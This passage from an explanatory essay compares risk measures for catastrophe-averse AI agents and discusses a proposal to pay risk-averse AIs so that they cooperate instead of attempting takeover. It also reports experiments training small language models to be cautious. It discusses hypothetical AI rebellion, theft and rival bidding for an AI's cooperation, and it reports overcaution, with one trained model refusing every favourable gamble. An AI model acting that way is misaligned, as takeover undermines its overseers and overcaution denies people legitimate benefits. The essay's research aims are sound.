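These ceilings can make an agent strict about rare disasters and relaxed about common mishaps, which no single alpha could do. The kitchen robot can carry its cup because a $5 loss is far below both ceilings on the tail, and it still refuses a one-in-100,000 chance of a $2 billion disaster in exchange for a $600 million benefit.

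If the chance of harm is below the smallest alpha on the list, say one in a billion, the agent accepts the gamble however large the loss. Making the agent fully sensitive to large losses requires ceilings at ever smaller alphas, where its probability estimates are least reliable.

### Boards of experts

Convex measures and VaR are both star-shaped, meaning that doubling a loss at least doubles its risk. If an agent with a star-shaped measure refuses a gamble at one size, it also refuses every larger version. But CVaR is star-shaped too, so this property doesn't guarantee any refusal. For star-shaped measures that are translation invariant, Herdegen and colleagues give a test that requires a gamble's risk divided by its size to approach the original gamble's worst loss as the gamble grows. The entropic measure passes, but CVaR at 5% fails because the ratio stays at −0.04L in the test gamble.

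Castagnoli and colleagues explain why a designer might still want a star-shaped measure that isn't convex. A supervising agency may ask several experts to each propose a convex measure, then take the median of their scores because an average is sensitive to outliers. The median is star-shaped, but it can penalise diversification. Suppose one expert is sure there will be a flood, another is sure there will be a fire, and a third expects neither. One plan loses 100 in a flood and another loses 100 in a fire. The median risk is zero for each plan but 100 for both together, so an agent that considered the plans one at a time would approve both.

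The median also depends on what most of the experts prefer. If two out of three use CVaR at 5%, the agent accepts the test gamble at every size. Castagnoli and colleagues describe another rule, a weighted average of the highest and lowest scores, for a central bank that has to combine the measures of national banks. If the highest score comes from the entropic measure and the lowest from CVaR at 5%, the agent refuses the test gamble once it is large enough, provided the highest score has more than about 3.8% of the weight.

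### Disaster thresholds

Engineers often prefer to cap the probability of a loss above some disaster threshold D. Suppose D is $10 million, the cap is 0.1%, and the agent otherwise maximises its average gain. The agent accepts the test gamble up to a harm of $10 million and refuses it beyond that, as it would with the three ceilings. But if the chance of harm is below 0.1%, it accepts a harm of any size, because the cap doesn't depend on how far a loss exceeds D.

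This can produce strange rankings. The cap forbids a 0.2% chance of losing $11 million but permits a 0.05% chance of losing $11 billion. If a flood is certain to cost more than $10 million whatever the agent does, the agent can't meet the cap, and the cap gives it no reason to limit the damage.

A designer can replace the single cap with a schedule that gets stricter as D rises, like the accident limits of some European regulators. For example, the chance of a loss above D might be limited to ($1 million / D)². A 1% chance of harm is then acceptable up to $10 million, and a one-in-a-million chance up to $1 billion. For a single possible harm, this is the same as limiting its score under the square-root distortion to $1 million. A distortion can therefore be useful as a dollar limit, even though an agent that used it as an objective would never refuse a gamble because of the gamble's size.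 The schedule doesn't reward diversification, so an agent could still get a large risk past it by dividing the risk into separate plans.

The table gives the scores of the test gamble as the stakes rise. A negative score means that the agent accepts.

| Harm L | CVaR at 5% | Entropic, γ = 1 per $1 million | Shortfall risk, K = $10 million | Three ceilings on CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$40 | −$287 | −$287 | −$287 |
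| $1 million | −$40,000 | −$274,000 | −$285,000 | −$287,000 |
| $100 million | −$4 million | $95 million | −$15 million | $90 million |
| $10 billion | −$400 million | $10.00 billion | $6.88 billion | $9.99 billion |
| Refuses above | never | $4.3 million | $287 million | $10 million |

### The case for constant absolute risk aversion

Economists call the attitude behind the entropic measure constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. In Forethought's June 2026 proposal, Thornley and MacAskill recommend it as the target for training AI systems, and compare it with rank-dependent utility among other rules. Their agent has the utility function

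u(w) = 1 − e^(−γw)

where w is its own wealth, including the present value of future payments.

Their first argument is that this utility has an upper limit. Suppose an AI thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of succeeding, and that there is a 51% chance its developer would pay it for cooperating. With γ at 0.01 per dollar, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, however much a takeover would bring. A risk-neutral AI would want about 98.0% of what it could gain by taking over. An AI with the square-root distortion and linear values would want 97.6%, so the distortion barely helps. The argument is decisive against linear values but not against distorting probabilities, since rank-dependent utility can combine the distortion with a utility curve that has an upper limit.

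Another argument for CARA is that the agent's choices don't depend on its wealth or on any independent risk it already faces. An AI that approximates CARA shouldn't become more willing to rebel as it gets richer. Distortion risk measures share only part of this advantage. Translation invariance makes a fixed amount of wealth irrelevant, but an independent risk can still change the agent's choices. The square-root agent refused an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 2.40 when it faced no other risk, but accepted it once it had a large uncertain loss from its other business.

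This independence makes CARA easy to reward accurately. A trainer can tell which of two gambles the AI should choose without knowing what it owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own. Thornley and MacAskill derive a rule for paying an AI during ordinary training so that the same behaviour maximises both its reward and its CARA utility. Under this rule, the payment for each unit of reward must raise the AI's utility by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1 and γ is 0.01, the AI earns $10.54 for the first unit and $69.31 for the ninth. The tenth would require an infinite payment, so the trainer has to cap the total reward.

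Their last argument is that an intelligent AI would have little reason to abandon CARA. CARA satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so an agent that uses it isn't vulnerable to the usual money pumps, which are sequences of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Rank-dependent utility violates one of those axioms. The long-run arguments against risk aversion also don't work against CARA.

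The coefficient can vary a great deal:

| γ per dollar | Value of an even chance of $2,001 | Payment that prevents rebellion | Refuses the test gamble above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $69 | $394 | $429 |
| 0.000001 | $1,000 | $3.94 million | $4.29 million |

The agent in the second row is almost risk-neutral about a thousand dollars and very cautious about tens of millions, a combination that no distortion risk measure can produce. Its payment comes to about $1,000 a day if it discounts the future at 10% a year. An extremely high coefficient would create a different danger, because an AI that is risk-averse enough will choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over cooperating for a 51% chance of $394.

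### The price of exponential caution

The upper limit on utility also makes the agent turn down very good gambles. However large the benefit, it refuses any harm greater than

(1/γ) × ln(1/p)

With γ at one per million dollars, the largest acceptable harm is $4.6 million at a probability of 1%, $13.8 million at one in a million and $27.6 million at one in a trillion. The acceptable harm rises only sixfold as the probability falls by a factor of ten billion. This is why Thornley and MacAskill's agent, with γ at 0.01, gives up a near-certainty of an enormous good to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000, when the largest loss it accepts at that probability is about 1,842.

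For much larger harms, the agent behaves almost like one that plans for the worst case. It would refuse to risk a $100 million harm unless the probability were below about one in 10^43, and nobody can estimate a probability that small. If every option carries some chance of the same huge harm, the agent in effect picks the option with the lowest chance and gives little weight to anything else. This is still better than CVaR at a very small alpha, which gave the plant controller no preference between a 1% and a 3% chance of an accident.

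Heavy tails are a more serious problem because the entropic measure is infinite for any loss that follows a power law. Capping losses makes the score finite, but the score can then depend almost entirely on where the designer puts the cap. For example, if losses start at $1 million and follow a power law with a tail exponent of 3, their average is $1.5 million. If the designer caps them at $10 billion, the probability of reaching the cap is one in a trillion, but the entropic score with γ at one per million dollars is $9.97 billion.

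Exponential utility also needs a natural unit of loss. Changing dollars to cents makes no difference if γ is adjusted to match, but someone still has to decide how large a loss must be before the agent becomes cautious. Market prices don't settle this for deaths or environmental damage, and disvalue has no natural unit. Thornley and MacAskill largely avoid the question because their curve applies to the AI's own resources. For the same reason, their proposal isn't a direct substitute for a catastrophe-averse objective, since an AI that is cautious about losing its own resources may not be cautious about harming other people.

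### Objections to the proposal

An AI that cares this much about disasters might refuse useful instructions because they slightly raise the risk of one. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI can use its pay to make a disaster less bad, which is also their answer to the worry that it would seize control. If it expects to receive and spend the payment in 90% of the cases where a disaster happens, it will tolerate instructions that make disaster up to ten times as likely. If it expects to do so in only 50% of those cases, it will tolerate at most a doubling of the risk. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because an instruction could multiply a very small risk by a thousand, and the AI would then need to be more than 99.9% sure of spending its payment.

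Payments also fail when the AI is more confident of a successful takeover than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this is true of extremely powerful systems. They hope to make deals with weaker systems first, including the same systems earlier in training, and to pay them for help with safety research. This depends on developers making these deals in time and being able to recognise good safety research.

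If a few hundred dollars can secure an AI's cooperation, a criminal or a rival AI might try to outbid the developer. The curve helps protect against this. If the AI thinks its developer has a 51% chance of paying $394 and an outsider has at most a 50% chance of paying anything, it will prefer the developer's offer even if the outsider promises the whole universe. This protection lasts only as long as the AI trusts the developer more than the outsider to pay.

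A subtler objection is that cooperation may be risky for an AI with goals of its own. Small purchases can change who meets whom, which people are born and eventually how many paperclips the world contains, whereas a successful takeover would give the AI control of the total. Thornley and MacAskill measure the payment needed for cooperation by how many paperclips the AI could make with it. In an example where takeover yields 1,000 paperclips, they calculate that uncertainty about the world's total, however large, raises the payment from about 392.95 paperclips to about 393.18.

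The most important objection concerns training. A developer can offer an AI real gambles over hundreds of dollars but can't safely offer it one with the world at stake, so caution learned from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Training might also change the AI's character in other ways, such as making it timid or easily satisfied. Researchers have begun to test whether the caution carries over and whether training has these side effects.

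### Training models to be risk-averse

Thornley and MacAskill point to a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose cautiously between gambles with only 32 examples. In 2026 Kristina Zhang, Thornley and four colleagues tested whether language models trained to be cautious on low-stakes gambles stay cautious when the stakes are larger. They trained the models using worked answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or changes to the model's internal activity. The caution produced by worked answers partly carried over to much larger stakes.

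Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing a character instead. (Thornley is a co-author here too, so this experiment and Zhang's are not independent checks on his proposal.) They wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the CARA formula and a γ of 0.01. They then trained four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families:

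1. The model answers an open-ended question about a risky decision, without seeing the constitution.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, which does see the constitution, calculates how likely it would have been to write each word.
3. Training makes the first model's words more likely where the copy favoured them and less likely where it did not.

The test used menus of gambles with numerical odds, which none of the 960 training questions included. Its "cooperate rate" is the share of answers in which the model picks the best option for a CARA agent, where a risk-neutral agent would pick something else. The table shows this rate averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last column gives the best result from three versions of Zhang's training, which Dhoot and colleagues repeated on the same models.

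| Model | Before training | After character training | Constitution in the prompt | Best of Zhang's methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 89% |

The Gemma models learned the character almost completely, but the Qwen models didn't. The comparison is biased in favor of character training because the reported constitution was the best of twelve, chosen using these same questions.

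The order reversed when they changed the format, for example by placing the decision within a longer task or giving the odds in words. Over four such tests, the character-trained Qwen models averaged 90% and 95%, compared with 57% and 50% for the best of Zhang's methods. On the Gemma models, Zhang's methods did better. The order may have reversed because models were told to reason briefly in the original test but could calculate at length in the new formats. The smaller Qwen model typically wrote nearly 4,000 tokens, or fragments of words, when dividing a budget.

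Caution about money carried over to some other resources. For Gemma-4-31B, the rate rose from 23% to 81% for hours of computing time but stayed at 15% for lives saved. It rose only from 21% to 26% for a user's money, but this may not be a failure, because the constitution required the model to follow the user's own attitude to risk. The result for lives is more worrying, because it suggests that an AI trained to protect its own wealth may not also be careful with people.

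Gemma-4-31B also became far too cautious in some formats. On 64 questions where the favourable gamble was correct even for a CARA agent, the untrained model always took it, even with the constitution in its prompt, and the trained model never did. When asked to divide a budget between a gamble and a safe option, the trained model always gave an answer closest to the best choice for an agent with ten times the intended risk aversion. Its median allocation to the gamble was zero, and its median answer was two tokens long. The model had apparently learned to avoid risk without learning how much to avoid, a problem that its 91% score on the main test did not show.

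The most consistent side effect was a preference for immediate rewards. In the best character-trained version of each model, the share of answers showing this preference rose from 7% to 36% for Gemma-4-31B and from 33% to 78% for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Qwen's increase may come from the training method, since training it on a control character who looks after a small mineral museum raised the share to 53%. Impatience would complicate Thornley and MacAskill's scheme, which pays for some safety research only years later, when people can judge it. General knowledge hardly changed, and power-seeking answers did not consistently increase.

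The experiment shows that developers can teach at least some models to be cautious about stated gambles. All four models are small by current standards, however. None had a real chance to seize anything, so the experiment does not show whether they would stay cautious if they did.

### Matching objectives to kinds of caution

The table shows which of the first section's four kinds of catastrophe aversion each objective provides when the agent compares acting with doing nothing.

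| Objective | Prefers likelier, smaller loss | More cautious as stakes grow | Limits chance of a loss above D | Overweights rare bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | in part | no | only to alpha, whatever D is | yes |
| Square-root distortion | yes | no | no | yes |
| Square-root distortion with a curved cost scale | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Entropic measure (CARA) | yes | yes | yes, more strictly as D rises | no |
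| Shortfall risk with the curve L + L²/K | yes | yes | no | no |
| Several ceilings on CVaR | once a tail ceiling matters | yes, down to the smallest alpha | yes, at each ceiling | once a tail ceiling matters |
| Median of experts' measures | depends on the experts | if most of the measures are | depends on the experts | depends on the experts |
| Cap on the chance of passing one threshold | no, and may do the reverse | only if the harm is likelier than the cap | yes, at that threshold | no |
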